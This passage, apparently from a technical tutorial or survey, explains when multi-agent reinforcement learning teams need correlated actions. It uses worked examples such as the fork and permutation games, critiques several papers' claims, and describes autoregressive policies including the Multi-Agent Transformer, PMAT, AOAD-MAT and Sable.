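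The best reward a shared policy can earn falls quickly as the team grows. *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a game for an even number $n$ of agents with two actions each. The team earns 1 only if the first half of the agents choose one action and the second half choose the other. A shared policy earns at most $2/2^n$, which is 0.125 for four agents and about 0.002 for ten. Separate policies can earn 1 at any team size. In Fu and colleagues' *permutation game*, $n$ agents with $n$ options each must all choose different options. A shared policy can do no better than uniform guessing, which succeeds 9.4% of the time with four agents, since 24 of the 256 joint actions succeed.

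This is an old difficulty in computer science. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (2026) cites Angluin's 1980 proof that processors in an anonymous network cannot break symmetry deterministically. Random choices can break it if there is time to retry. If the units at the fork each tossed a fair coin and retried after every collision, only about 3% of attempts would still be unresolved after five rounds. In a single timestep, their probability of success cannot exceed 0.5.

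The usual remedy is an agent ID in the input, as in OpenAI Five. Fu and colleagues tested it in a grid game called Bridge, where two agents must cross a narrow bridge in opposite directions and one has to wait. A shared policy without the ID scored −0.64. A shared policy with it scored −0.48, the best possible, as did separate networks. The results in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge were more mixed. These are median win rates over six training runs:

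| StarCraft map | Shared with ID | Shared without ID | Separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 marines against 6 | 89% | 35% | 44% |
| 10 marines against 11 | 97% | 87% | 78% |
| 6 hydralisks against 8 zealots | 88% | 80% | 11% |
| Mixed army (MMM2) | 91% | 92% | 13% |

StarCraft soldiers stand in different places and therefore have different observations, so exact symmetry cannot explain the whole benefit of the ID. The last column shows that a policy's performance depends on more than what it can represent. Separate networks can represent anything that the network with an ID can, but they did far worse on the larger maps. Fu and colleagues attribute this to model size, since separate networks have more parameters in total and less data for each network. In five of six football scenarios, separate networks did about as well as the ID version or better.

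Removing agent IDs can also disturb learning. In an ablation in *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), agents without IDs had fully symmetric policies. Their updates lost diversity, which amplified small perturbations into persistent noise.

### Total correlation

Information theory gives a measure of how far a product policy must fall short of a given joint behaviour. The *entropy* $H(P)$ of a distribution is the average of $\log_2 \frac{1}{P(\mathbf{a})}$, in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* measures how badly a distribution $Q$ approximates a target $P$, as the average under $P$ of the logarithm of their ratio. If $Q$ is a product of separate distributions $q_i$, the logarithm splits into a sum:

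$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{\mathbf{a}} P(\mathbf{a}) \log_2 \frac{P(\mathbf{a})}{\prod_i q_i(a_i)} = -H(P) - \sum_i \sum_{a_i} P_i(a_i) \log_2 q_i(a_i)$$

Here $P_i$ is the marginal distribution of agent $i$, meaning how often the target has that agent choose each option. By Gibbs' inequality, the term for agent $i$, including its minus sign, is at least $H(P_i)$, and it equals $H(P_i)$ when $q_i = P_i$. The best product approximation therefore copies the marginals, and the remaining divergence is the *total correlation* of the target:

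$$C(P) = \sum_i H(P_i) - H(P)$$

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2022), in *On the Learning of Non-Autoregressive Transformers*, prove this for text generators that predict all the words of a sentence at once, and nothing in the proof depends on the outputs being words. For the examples so far, it gives these values in bits:

| Target behaviour | Sum of separate entropies | Joint entropy | Total correlation |
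|---|---|---|---|
| Even mix of the two solutions at the fork | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Peshkin's diet | 0.94 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Even mix of all 24 solutions to the four-agent permutation game | 8 | 4.58 | 3.42 |

At the fork, each unit goes left half the time, so each unit's choice has one bit of entropy. The joint choice also has only one bit, because the first unit's choice determines the second's. The best product approximation gives each good joint action a probability of 1/4 instead of 1/2, which is a loss of one bit.

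A policy can lose bits relative to the target without losing reward. The best product approximation at the fork is two fair coins, which earn 0.5. A policy that always plays (left, right) earns 1, but its divergence from the even mix is infinite because it never plays (right, left). Taking the divergence in the opposite direction, $D(Q \,\|\, P)$, reverses the ranking. The fixed policy is one bit from the target, and the two coins are infinitely far from it because they sometimes collide, which the target never does. *Generation Order and Parallel Decoding in Masked Diffusion Models* (2026) draws the same distinction for text. Total correlation measures how much dependence is lost on average, while its reverse counterpart measures how often and how severely independent sampling produces implausible combinations.

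Which of the two matters depends on the training objective. A policy trained to imitate recorded games by maximum likelihood minimises $D(P \,\|\, Q)$, so it tends to blend different solutions. Machine-translation experiments by Huang, Tao and colleagues show how much this can reduce output quality. They used BLEU, which scores a translation by comparing it with human reference translations. For English to German, they estimated a total correlation of 2.5 bits, and a model that predicted all words at once scored 11.8, compared with 27.1 for one that wrote word by word. On a synthetic dataset with a total correlation of 0.9 bits, the gap was only 0.35 points. They used only four datasets, and BLEU gaps are not strictly comparable between them. Reward-based training penalises collisions but doesn't penalise a policy for ignoring a second solution, so at the fork the policy settles on one.

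### Why a deterministic product policy is enough for the best return

If every agent observes the full state, restricting the team to product policies does not lower the best achievable return. In any state, the value of a randomised joint choice is an average of the values $Q(s, \mathbf{a})$ of individual joint actions, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. The team can therefore do at least as well by always playing one best joint action $(a_1^*, \dots, a_n^*)$, which is a product policy where each agent $i$ chooses $a_i^*$ with probability 1.

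The result holds even when the reward ties the agents' choices closely together. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Submodular Trajectory Rewards* (Zolfimoselo, Geroliminis and Kamgarpour, 2026) studies teams such as drones that monitor traffic, where a second drone on the same road at the same time adds no information. Each drone's best action therefore depends heavily on where the others are and have been. The paper shows that if every agent knows the joint history, some product policy is still optimal, so the agents don't need to coordinate their sampling.

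In a fixed environment, a common random signal cannot raise the best expected return of a team with partial observation either. Suppose the team tosses a coin that everyone can see and follows one set of local policies for heads and another for tails. Its expected return is the average of the two sets' returns, so using the better set every time does at least as well.

These arguments show that a good product policy exists, but the agents still have to find it and agree on it. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, notes that treating a team game as a single decision problem over joint actions preserves the optimal value but loses information about which of several optimal joint actions each agent will pick. A central planner doesn't need that information because it can choose any of them, but independent learners have to coordinate on the same one.

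### When correlated sampling still matters

Even where correlation cannot raise the best return, it can help agents explore. Peshkin and colleagues discuss a game in which the first agent chooses between a safe branch that returns 5 and a risky one. On the risky branch, both agents choose again, and they receive 10 if their choices match and −10 if they differ. While both choose at random, the risky branch returns 0 on average, so the first agent learns to avoid it. The second agent then has no reason to settle on either option. As long as it picks each with a probability between 0.25 and 0.75, the first agent cannot do better than the safe branch, and gradient learning can stop there with a return of 5.

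Learning can get stuck at a *Nash policy*, where no agent can improve the return by changing its own part alone. Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Context-Aware Bayesian Network Actor-Critic Methods for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, note that in theory and in experiments, gradient ascent over product policies, where agents choose independently, is only guaranteed to reach a Nash policy. If the second agent could see the first agent's choice, it would only have to learn to match it, and the risky branch would soon have a higher expected return than the safe one. They prove that gradient ascent reaches a global optimum when each agent conditions on all earlier choices. The proof assumes that agents observe the full state, that gradient ascent converges, and that every combination of state and earlier actions keeps a positive probability.

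Designers may also want one policy to represent several solutions, for instance so that it can adapt to new circumstances or work with people. In the permutation game, an optimal product policy must be deterministic, so its entropy is zero. An autoregressive joint policy, the subject of the next section, can cover all $n!$ solutions with an entropy of $\log(n!)$. When Fu and colleagues trained both kinds on the four-agent version, the autoregressive policy found all 24 solutions, while separate policies always converged to one.

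Hidden information gives an agent another reason to condition on a teammate's choice. Suppose only one corridor at the fork is passable for the first unit, with equal chances of being the left or the right, and only the first unit can see which. The second unit has to guess and is correct half the time. If it chooses after seeing the first unit's choice, it is always correct. The correlation here is a form of communication, and a coin flip that both units can see would not help. If both units could see which corridor was passable, a product policy would be perfect again.

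Finally, the team may face opponents who learn. Suppose two units must attack the same side, and the attack succeeds only if the opponent is guarding the other side. An opponent who has learned the team's habits will stop any deterministic attack. If the units share a coin flip that the opponent cannot see, they can attack together on a random side and succeed half the time. Units that randomise independently succeed at most a quarter of the time against the best defence, because they must also choose the same side by chance. The argument for a deterministic optimum fails here because it holds only when the environment does not adapt to the policy.

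### Choosing exactly two of five

Gupta, Hare and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Graph Policies*, make a much stronger claim about independent policies. Their example is a group of five drones, exactly two of which must ascend to relay communications. If each drone ascends with probability $p$, the chance that exactly two do so is

$$\binom{5}{2} p^2 (1-p)^3$$

The best value is $p = 0.4$, which gives a success probability of $10 \times 0.16 \times 0.216 = 0.3456$. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the team fails nearly 65% of the time "despite optimal independent policies" and attribute the failure to the product form.

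The calculation applies to drones that all ascend with the same probability, but independent policies can give each drone a different one. If drones 1 and 2 always ascend and the other three never do, the team succeeds every time. This is a product policy with probabilities (1, 1, 0, 0, 0), and a shared network with an agent ID can represent it. If only drone 1 has a fixed role, always ascending, and the other four each ascend with probability 0.25, the success rate still rises to 42%.

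An even mix of all ten possible pairs has a total correlation of 1.53 bits, and its best product approximation puts $2^{-1.53} = 0.3456$ of its probability on correct joint actions. The figure of 0.3456 is therefore the success rate of independent drones that must use every pair equally often, not an upper limit for independent drones in general.

Gupta and colleagues' formal proof that independent policies can be suboptimal has a similar weakness, because it compares controllers that have different information. The proof starts with a game in which two agents earn 1 for choosing the same action, which they acknowledge independent agents can solve. It then adds a hidden state, 0 or 1 with equal probability, which both agents must match without observing it. Independent agents now earn at most 0.5 on average, but so does a central controller with the same observations. Only a controller that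 can see the hidden state earns 1.

For the task in which exactly one of $N$ agents must act, the same appendix claims that every product policy is at least $\log N$ away from the even mix of solutions, but its derivation gives $(N-1)\log\frac{N}{N-1}$. Both formulas give one bit for two agents. For three agents, the true gap is 1.17 bits instead of 1.58, and it stays below 1.45 bits for any team size.

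Their main experiment also tests access to information. Six agents each receive a private random number between 0 and 1, and the two with the highest numbers must act. If each agent acts when its own number is above 2/3, the team succeeds 32.9% of the time, which Gupta and colleagues treat as the highest rate independent policies can reach. Their own method, Action-Graph Policies, succeeded 95.7% of the time, and the other methods ranged from 23.2% to 45.0%. But if every agent could see all six numbers, each could act when its own was among the top two, and this product policy would always succeed. Action-Graph Policies, covered in a later section, combine information from all the agents' observations before anyone acts. The best of the other methods also passes messages between agents during execution, which is a simpler explanation for its 45.0% than the sampling effects and training bias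 that Gupta and colleagues suggest.

### Missing information, symmetry breaking or correlation

Three different limits can all hold a two-agent team to a success rate of 0.5:

| Limit | Example | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | Both agents must match a hidden state | Observing the state |
| Missing symmetry breaking | A shared network without an ID controls both units at the fork | An agent ID or separate weights |
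| Missing correlation | Separate policies must use both solutions at the fork equally often | A shared random signal, or choosing in sequence |

A designer can find out which limit applies by changing the inputs, but not from the score alone. At the fork, giving each unit an ID raises the best possible score from 0.5 to 1, while more observations of the environment don't help if both units already see the same things. In the hidden-state game, an ID makes no difference. Missing correlation is the problem only if the team is supposed to mix solutions, or has to mix them to be unpredictable.

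A shared random signal removes that limit only if it has enough values. *Latent-Kernel Discrete Flow Maps for Few-Step Generation* (2026) proves that for $L$ outputs, a signal with $M$ values recovers at most $(L-1)\log_2 M$ bits of total correlation. One coin flip is enough for the fork. An exact even mix in the four-agent permutation game needs a signal with 24 values, because a product policy that never fails can produce only one assignment for each signal value. A shared signal also doesn't break symmetry. If two copies of a network without an ID receive the same coin flip, they still produce identical probabilities, so they collide at the fork at least half the time.

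## Choosing actions one agent at a time

An autoregressive joint policy samples the sub-actions in order, and each agent's probabilities depend on what the earlier agents chose. The environment receives all the sub-actions together, after the last agent has chosen. At the fork, the first unit can pick either corridor with equal probability, and the second can take the other one. The pair then uses both solutions equally often and never collides, without a shared random signal.

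### The chain rule

The definition of conditional probability gives $P(a_1, a_2) = P(a_1)\,P(a_2 \mid a_1)$. Applying it again for each further agent gives the chain rule:

$$\pi(\mathbf{a} \mid \mathbf{o}) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \pi(a_i \mid \mathbf{o}, a_1, \dots, a_{i-1})$$

Every joint distribution can be written this way, but only some can be written as a product policy. Counting the free probabilities for five units with 10 options each confirms this. The first unit has nine. The second needs a separate distribution for each of the first unit's 10 options, which makes 90, and the next three units need 900, 9,000 and 90,000. The total is 99,999, the same as for a general joint policy.

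A table of all these probabilities would be as long as the list of joint actions, so the network computes each distribution only when the program uses it. There are 11,111 possible distributions, one for each sequence of earlier choices, but a single timestep uses only five of them, with 50 logits in total. The logarithm of the joint probability is still a sum with one term per unit, so policy-gradient learning works as before.

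Some other quantities become harder to compute. To find how often the fifth unit fires overall, the program would have to average over 10,000 combinations of earlier choices, or estimate the answer by sampling. Picking the most probable option at each step can also miss the most probable joint action. Suppose the first unit goes left with probability 0.6 and right with probability 0.4. The second unit then has two equally likely options if the first went left, but only one if it went right. Choosing step by step picks left and ends with a joint action of probability 0.3, while the joint action that starts with right has probability 0.4.

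In practice, a network of limited size may approximate some distributions poorly. The formula also assumes that every agent's input contains the whole joint observation $\mathbf{o}$. Fu and colleagues give each agent only its own observation and the actions of earlier agents, but they claim full generality only for the centralised case.

### Four agents, 24 solutions

Suppose that in the four-agent permutation game, where all the agents must choose different numbers, the first three happen to pick 3, 1 and 4. A policy that covers all 24 solutions evenly then works like this:

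| Agent | Numbers already taken | Numbers left | Probability of each | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | None | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1/4 | 2 |
| Second | 3 | 1, 2, 4 | 1/3 | 1.58 |
| Third | 3, 1 | 2, 4 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Fourth | 3, 1, 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Each solution has a probability of 1/4 × 1/3 × 1/2 × 1 = 1/24, and the entropies add up to $\log_2 24 = 4.58$ bits. With $n$ agents, agent $i$ gives each remaining number a probability of $1/(n-i+1)$. (The proof by Fu and colleagues prints $1/(n-i)$, which would mean dividing by zero for the last agent.)

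Sampling actions in sequence also breaks the symmetry between copies of a shared network, because the second copy receives the first agent's choice as an extra input. Fu and colleagues could therefore leave the agent ID out of their autoregressive policies.

### An attention-based policy in Bridge, StarCraft and football

For games with richer observations, Fu and colleagues built a small attention network that all agents share. It processes one agent at a time:

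1. The program splits the agent's observation into slots. In StarCraft these describe the agent itself, its possible moves, its allies and its enemies. An embedding layer turns each entry into a vector of 64 numbers.
2. For each ally that has already chosen an action in this timestep, the program adds an embedding of that action to the ally's vector.
3. A self-attention layer mixes the vectors.
4. The policy head takes the mixed vector for the agent itself and outputs the logits.

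The network stays the same size no matter how many allies have already chosen. It masks out allies the agent can't see, along with their actions, so an agent doesn't always condition on every earlier choice.

During training, Fu and colleagues also shuffled the order of the agents at every timestep so that the network would not depend on one order. They applied the policy gradient to every partial sequence, meaning the first agent alone, the first two agents, and so on up to all $n$ agents, so the first agent's log-probability counts $n$ times in the update and the last agent's only once.

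They tested the policy in Bridge, where one of two agents has to wait while the other crosses. A policy that knows both solutions should be undecided when the agents stand at opposite ends of the bridge, so they measured its entropy there:

| Version | Entropy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Separate policies | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Autoregressive, complete | 0.74 | 0.03 |
| Without partial sequences | 0.02 | 0.01 |
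| Without random order | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| Without attention | 0.60 | 0.44 |

An even choice between two actions has an entropy of 0.69, assuming Fu and colleagues used natural logarithms, as is usual. The complete version's entropy is close to this, and in recordings its first agent sometimes crosses and sometimes steps aside, while the second does the opposite. Fu and colleagues call all three techniques critical. The evidence for this is clearest for partial sequences, since the policy collapsed to one solution without them. Removing either of the other two techniques mainly made the results less reliable.

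In one StarCraft scenario, two marines fought a single enemy that walked towards whichever marine attacked it. With the autoregressive policy, the marines stood still and took turns firing, so the enemy went back and forth between them until it died. Marines with independent policies kept moving to stay at a safe distance. On another map, three units spread out to different corners so that each faced only one or two of the five enemies. In a football scenario with three attackers against a defender and a goalkeeper, the attackers passed the ball through all three players before shooting, whereas attackers with independent policies shot from long range.

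Product policies may still be able to represent these strategies, even though Fu and colleagues never saw the other policy-gradient methods produce them. For example, if both marines can see the enemy, the rule "fire if the enemy is closer to your partner" would produce much the same alternation. In the football scenario, the autoregressive policy won only slightly more often than a shared policy with an agent ID (92.7% against 90.7%), and both won every game on the map with five enemies.

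To test the effect on reward more directly, they gave HAPPO, an algorithm whose agents normally act independently, the actions of earlier agents as an extra input. These are median win rates over six runs in football:

| Scenario | HAPPO | Autoregressive HAPPO |
|---|---|---|
| Three against one | 95.1% | 94.9% |
| Easy counterattack | 54.1% | 60.5% |
| Hard counterattack | 29.2% | 16.7% |
| Corner | 35.4% | 39.1% |
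| Pass and shoot | 93.5% | 95.0% |
| Run, pass and shoot | 98.7% | 97.7% |

In the counterattacks and the corner, the standard deviations were between 35 and 44 points, so none of these differences means much. Fu and colleagues recommend the autoregressive form mainly for finding diverse behaviour. They acknowledge that, with their extra training techniques, it learns more slowly than separate policies, particularly in large teams.

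### The Multi-Agent Transformer

Wen, Kuba and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning is A Sequence Modeling Problem*, were more interested in winning. Their Multi-Agent Transformer (MAT) treats the list of observations as an input sequence and the list of actions as an output sequence, in the way a translation program treats two sentences. One timestep works as follows:

1. The *encoder* receives every agent's observation, each with an agent ID attached. Its self-attention layers let every observation affect every other, and it outputs one vector $\hat{o}_i$ and one value estimate per agent.
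2. The *decoder* receives these vectors and a start symbol in place of an earlier action. It outputs the first agent's distribution, from which the program samples an action.
3. The program feeds this action back into the decoder, which outputs the second agent's distribution, and so on to the last agent.
4. The program sends all the actions to the environment together.

The decoder uses *masked* attention, in which each position can draw only on earlier positions, so no agent's distribution can depend on a later agent's action. A second attention layer combines actions with observations. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective State-Space Models* (2024) describes this layer as comparing queries from the observations with the actions. This layer is also masked, but the mask hides little because each vector from the encoder already contains information about the whole team.

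The masks also make fast training possible. During training, the program has already recorded all the actions, so it can give the decoder the whole sequence, shifted by one place, and get every agent's distribution in a single pass. With 27 marines, playing a timestep takes 27 decoder passes and learning from it takes one. According to *SrSv* (2025), MAT's published code wastes computation during play, because each pass computes every agent's distribution and the program uses only one. With 27 marines, the code computes 729 distributions to choose 27 actions.

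### The advantage decomposition

Wen and colleagues justify the design with a theorem about the *advantage*, the amount by which an action's expected return exceeds the average under the current policy. Let $Q(\mathbf{o}, a_1, \dots, a_i)$ be the expected return if the first $i$ agents take the given actions and the others follow the policy. Agent $i$'s advantage, given the earlier choices, is

$$A_i = Q(\mathbf{o}, a_1, \dots, a_i) - Q(\mathbf{o}, a_1, \dots, a_{i-1})$$

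In the sum of these terms, each $Q$ cancels against the next except for the last and the first, and with no actions given, $Q$ is simply $V$:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} A_i = Q(\mathbf{o}, \mathbf{a}) - V(\mathbf{o})$$

Suppose both units at the fork independently choose left or right with equal probability, so $V = 0.5$. If the first unit goes left, the expected reward is still 0.5, so its advantage is 0. If the second then goes right, the reward is 1 and its advantage is +0.5. The two advantages add up to +0.5, the advantage of the joint action. If the second unit chooses first, the total is the same, but the first unit's action has the +0.5 advantage.

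The theorem implies that if each agent in turn picks an action with a positive advantage, the joint action is better than average. The agents don't have to compare whole joint actions.

An action that is better than average is not necessarily the best one. In Peshkin and colleagues' game with a safe and a risky branch, $V = 2.5$ when both agents choose at random. The risky branch then has an advantage of −2.5, even though the best joint action starts with it.

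MAT's training procedure does not calculate the separate advantages. It uses *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how far one update can change the policy. For each agent it computes the ratio

$$r_i = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_i \mid \hat{\mathbf{o}}, a_1, \dots, a_{i-1})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_i \mid \hat{\mathbf{o}}, a_1, \dots, a_{i-1})}$$

and maximises the smaller of $r_i \hat{A}$ and $\text{clip}(r_i, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}$. With $\epsilon = 0.05$, there is no further gain once a good action has become 5% more probable. The estimate $\hat{A}$ is the advantage of the whole joint action and is the same for every agent. The theorem therefore motivates choosing in sequence, but the agents do not receive the separate credit that it defines.

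Wen and colleagues also claim that every MAT update improves the team's return, as in the theory behind HAPPO. That theory concerns an idealised update, which PPO's clipping only approximates. MAT trains faster than HAPPO in large teams because it updates all the agents at once instead of one after another.

### How much the decoder adds

Wen and colleagues compared MAT with MAPPO, which trains a shared policy with PPO, and with MAT-Dec, which keeps MAT's encoder as a critic but gives each agent an independent policy. These are win rates on some of the harder StarCraft maps:

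| Map | MAT | MAT-Dec | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 marines against 6 | 90.6% | 83.1% | 88.2% |
| 25 marines against 25 | 100% | 86.9% | 100% |
| 27 marines against 30 | 100% | 95.3% | 93.1% |
| 6 hydralisks against 8 zealots | 98.8% | 93.8% | 88.4% |
| Mixed army (MMM2) | 93.8% | 91.2% | 81.8% |

MAT tied with MAT-Dec on five of the 15 maps and beat it on the other ten, with an average lead of 3.8 points across all 15. Wen and colleagues take this as evidence for the decoder. But Amato explains that an agent in MAT-Dec acts only on its own observation, while an agent in MAT also has information from the other agents' observations. The lead could come from seeing more observations, seeing earlier actions, or both.

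An encoder-only version is a better test because its agents share their observations but choose independently. Wen and colleagues report that the complete MAT beat this version too, on one task with interchangeable agents and one whose agents differ from each other, but they show the result only as learning curves.

MAT can also transfer between teams of different sizes. After training on eight StarCraft maps, it did poorly on most new maps without further training. But after training on a tenth of the usual number of examples from a new map, it won 71.2% of games with 27 marines against 30. MAPPO won 26.8% after the same preparation, and a MAT without the earlier training won 0.3%.

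### Does the order matter?

The chain rule holds for any order of agents. In the permutation game, the order makes no difference because the agents are interchangeable, but it can matter when agents have different information. Suppose only the first unit at the fork can see which corridor is passable for it. The pair always succeeds if that unit chooses first, but only half the time if the second unit does.

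MAT's agents do not have this problem because the encoder combines all their observations, so the order in which they choose can affect only how easily the network learns. With a fixed order, the network has one set of conditional distributions to learn, but with random orders it has to learn many, and ten agents can choose in 3.6 million orders.

Published descriptions of MAT differ on whether the agent order is fixed or random. Wen and colleagues write that they shuffle the agents at every iteration, so they mark each observation with an agent ID instead of its position. In their tests on a simulated robot, the ID worked much better than the position. Later papers describe MAT as using a fixed order, or treat random order as a separate variant.

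Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PMAT*, make the order itself something to learn. Their argument starts from football, where they think a player with a good shooting position should decide first, so that the player with the ball can respond by passing. A small network gives each agent a score $z_i$ based on its encoder vector. The program draws the first agent with a softmax over all the scores, the second with a softmax over the remaining agents, and so on. The probability of an order $\sigma$ is

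$$P(\sigma) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{e^{z_{\sigma(i)}}}{\sum_{j \ge i} e^{z_{\sigma(j)}}}$$

which statisticians call the Plackett–Luce model. For three agents with $e^{z}$ equal to 4, 2 and 1, the order from highest to lowest has a probability of 4/7 × 2/3 = 0.38, and the reverse order has 1/7 × 1/3 = 0.05. Simply sorting the agents would not work in training, because a small change in a score usually leaves the order unchanged and gives no gradient. With sampling, PPO can raise the probability of orders that led to a high joint advantage. During evaluation, the program does sort the agents by score.

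PMAT won 99.4% of games with 10 marines against 11, while MAT won 97.5%. The gap was larger with the mixed army, where PMAT won 85.0% and MAT 75.0%, and in an easy football counterattack, where they scored 0.899 and 0.780. PMAT also beat a version of MAT that used random orders, whose results varied widely in some tasks. Hu and colleagues conclude that order matters most when agents have different roles.

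They ran each experiment only three times, however, and results for the same algorithms differ far more between papers. With the mixed army, Wen and colleagues trained for 10 million steps and Hu and colleagues for 5 million, with small corrections to the environment:

| Algorithm, mixed army | 10 million steps | 5 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| MAT | 93.8% | 75.0% |
| MAPPO | 81.8% | 58.8% |
| HAPPO | 0.3% | 61.9% |
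| PMAT | Not tested | 85.0% |

Training for half as long can explain MAT's lower score, but not HAPPO's much higher one. Because implementation and settings can change scores this much, a 10-point gain over three runs is only suggestive. Hu and colleagues also chose the scoring network's settings separately for different tasks.

### Choosing the next agent along the way

PMAT fixes the entire order before any agent acts. In *AOAD-MAT* (Takayama and Fujita, 2025), the decoder picks the order one agent at a time, as the agents choose their actions. At each step, it outputs the current agent's action and which agent goes next. The designers pick the first agent in advance. Both outputs use the same input, which contains the earlier actions but not the current agent's, so the choice of the next agent can't depend on the latest action.

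The training objective multiplies the PPO ratio for the action by the ratio for the next agent and clips the product. If both probabilities rise by 3%, the product rises by 6.1% and passes a 5% limit that neither would reach alone. Clipping the product worked better than adding two separate losses.

AOAD-MAT's clearest gain over MAT was on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot with each of its six joints treated as an agent. Over five runs of 100 million steps, AOAD-MAT reached an average reward of 13,686 and MAT reached 11,970. Lowering MAT's clipping limit and adjusting its training settings was enough to raise its average to 12,778, which accounts for nearly half of the gain. The remaining difference of 908 is smaller than AOAD-MAT's standard deviation of 1,286.

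In StarCraft, nearly all the versions reached a 100% win rate at their best, so Takayama and Fujita averaged the best 5%, 25% and 50% of the evaluations. They say that AOAD-MAT was consistently highest, but on a map with eight units against nine, plain MAT averaged 99.2% over the best half and AOAD-MAT averaged 95.3%.

Their comparison of fixed orders gives better evidence about the effect of order. On HalfCheetah, having agents choose in order from the rear foot to the front foot worked better than the reverse throughout training. A fixed order was slightly better than a random one, and the learned order was best. In StarCraft battles between small groups of identical units, results were more stable when a unit in the middle chose first. With the mixed army, the position of the first unit to choose mattered less.

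AOAD-MAT's lead on HalfCheetah appeared after about 80 million steps, when the network's predictions of the agent order had become more certain. Takayama and Fujita suggest that settling on a good order caused the improvement. But in another of their experiments, giving more weight to predicting the next agent made the predictions certain sooner and produced the worst performance, which weakens this explanation.

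Random order may still be useful when the aim is to keep several solutions. In Bridge, it made the entropy of Fu and colleagues' policy much more consistent. But in Hu and colleagues' tests, it made MAT's performance less stable. *Bridging MARL to SARL* (2026) instead proposes a version of MAT designed not to depend on order.

### Scaling to hundreds of agents

MAT's attention compares every agent with every other, so the time and memory it needs grow with the square of the number of agents. MAT can also use only the timesteps that fit into its input, and in most of Wen and colleagues' experiments the input held only the current timestep. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective State-Space Models* replaces attention with a layer whose time and memory use grows in proportion to the number of agents, and reports performance similar to MAT's.

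Mahjoub, Abramowitz and colleagues (2024), in *Sable*, use *retention*, a mechanism from language modelling that condenses earlier inputs into a matrix $S$ of fixed size. In its basic form, each new input with key $k$, value $v$ and query $q$ updates the matrix and produces an output:

$$S \leftarrow \kappa S + k^{\top} v, \qquad \text{output} = qS$$

Here $k$, $v$ and $q$ are row vectors that the network computes from the input, and $\kappa$, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of older inputs. Adding an agent requires one more update to the matrix instead of a new comparison with every other agent. The matrix also carries over from one timestep to the next, which gives the team a memory. During training, the network can process whole sequences of timesteps in parallel.

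Sable had the best results on 34 of 45 tasks. With teams of up to 512 agents, it ran as many as 6.5 times more steps per second than MAT. Mahjoub and colleagues also report that Sable can handle thousands of agents with about as much memory as IPPO, whose agents learn independently. Sable still chooses actions one agent at a time, so choosing takes longer for larger teams.

In *Oryx*, Formanek (2025) adapts Sable to learn only from recorded games, and reports the best results so far on more than 80% of 65 datasets. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a single model of this kind controls teams of very different sizes. It sends two agents quickly through a warehouse to find a shelf, and in a task with 32 agents, where any collision ends the episode, it moves those that have finished into a corner, out of the others'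 way.

### What choosing in sequence costs

The most predictable drawback is delay. If a decoder pass takes 2 milliseconds, choosing actions for five heroes takes 10 milliseconds per timestep, which would fit easily into the 133 milliseconds that OpenAI Five has between actions. A hundred units would take 200 milliseconds, which is too long. Extra processors help little, because each pass depends on the previous agent's action.

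Mistakes can also spread from earlier agents to later ones, since no agent can revise its choice after seeing what later agents do. In the permutation game, the team fails if any number is repeated. If every agent after the first has a 2% chance of repeating a number, a team of four succeeds 94% of the time and a team of 50 only 37%. An unusual early choice also puts later agents in a situation they rarely met in training, and the last of five units with 10 options each can face 10,000 combinations of earlier choices. Choosing in order helps, however, when a later agent can compensate, as at the fork, where the second unit can adapt to either choice by the first.

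If the agents run on separate machines, they also have to communicate. Fu and colleagues note that their method requires each agent to broadcast its action to every later agent, and assumes that no message is lost. If the first unit's message doesn't arrive, the second unit at the fork can only guess. A fixed rule of "first left, second right" needs no message. MAT also needs the agents' observations, so Amato classes it as central control during execution, although many papers describe it as centralised training with decentralised execution.

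Agents that all have the same observations can avoid these messages by agreeing on a random seed beforehand. Each agent then runs the whole sequence itself, gets the same joint action as its teammates and carries out its own part. This removes the communication but not the delay, and every agent has to do the computation for the entire team.

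## Other ways to make agents' actions depend on one another

Several designs fall between independent sampling and a full chain. In a *Bayesian-network policy*, each agent conditions on the actions of only a few earlier agents. *Conditional policy factorisation* trains the agents with a chain, then lets them act independently. In *Action-Graph Policies*, the agents exchange information before any of them chooses an action. *Discrete diffusion policies* fill in the joint action over several rounds.

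One test separates these designs. Fix every agent's observations, sample the joint action many times, and check whether the agents' actions are still correlated.

| Design | What passes between agents | When | Correlated once all observations are fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | Sampled actions, from some agents to others | While the agents choose | Yes, unless the network has no links |
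| Conditional policy factorisation | Sampled actions in training, nothing afterwards | Training only | In training yes, in execution no |
| Action-Graph Policies | Information from everyone's observations | Before any agent chooses | No |
| Discrete diffusion | A partly completed joint action | Between rounds | Yes, if there is more than one round |

### A few parents for each agent

Chen and Zhang draw the dependence between agents as a graph of arrows without cycles. An arrow from one agent to another makes the first a *parent* of the second, which receives its parents' actions before it samples its own. With $a_{P(i)}$ for the actions of agent $i$'s parents, the joint policy is

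$$\pi(\mathbf{a} \mid s) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i(a_i \mid s, a_{P(i)})$$

A graph without arrows gives a product policy, and a graph with all $n(n-1)/2$ possible arrows gives the full chain. For five units with 10 options each, the product policy has 45 free probabilities and the full chain has 99,999. If each unit after the first has only the previous unit as its parent, the policy has 9 + 4 × 90 = 369.

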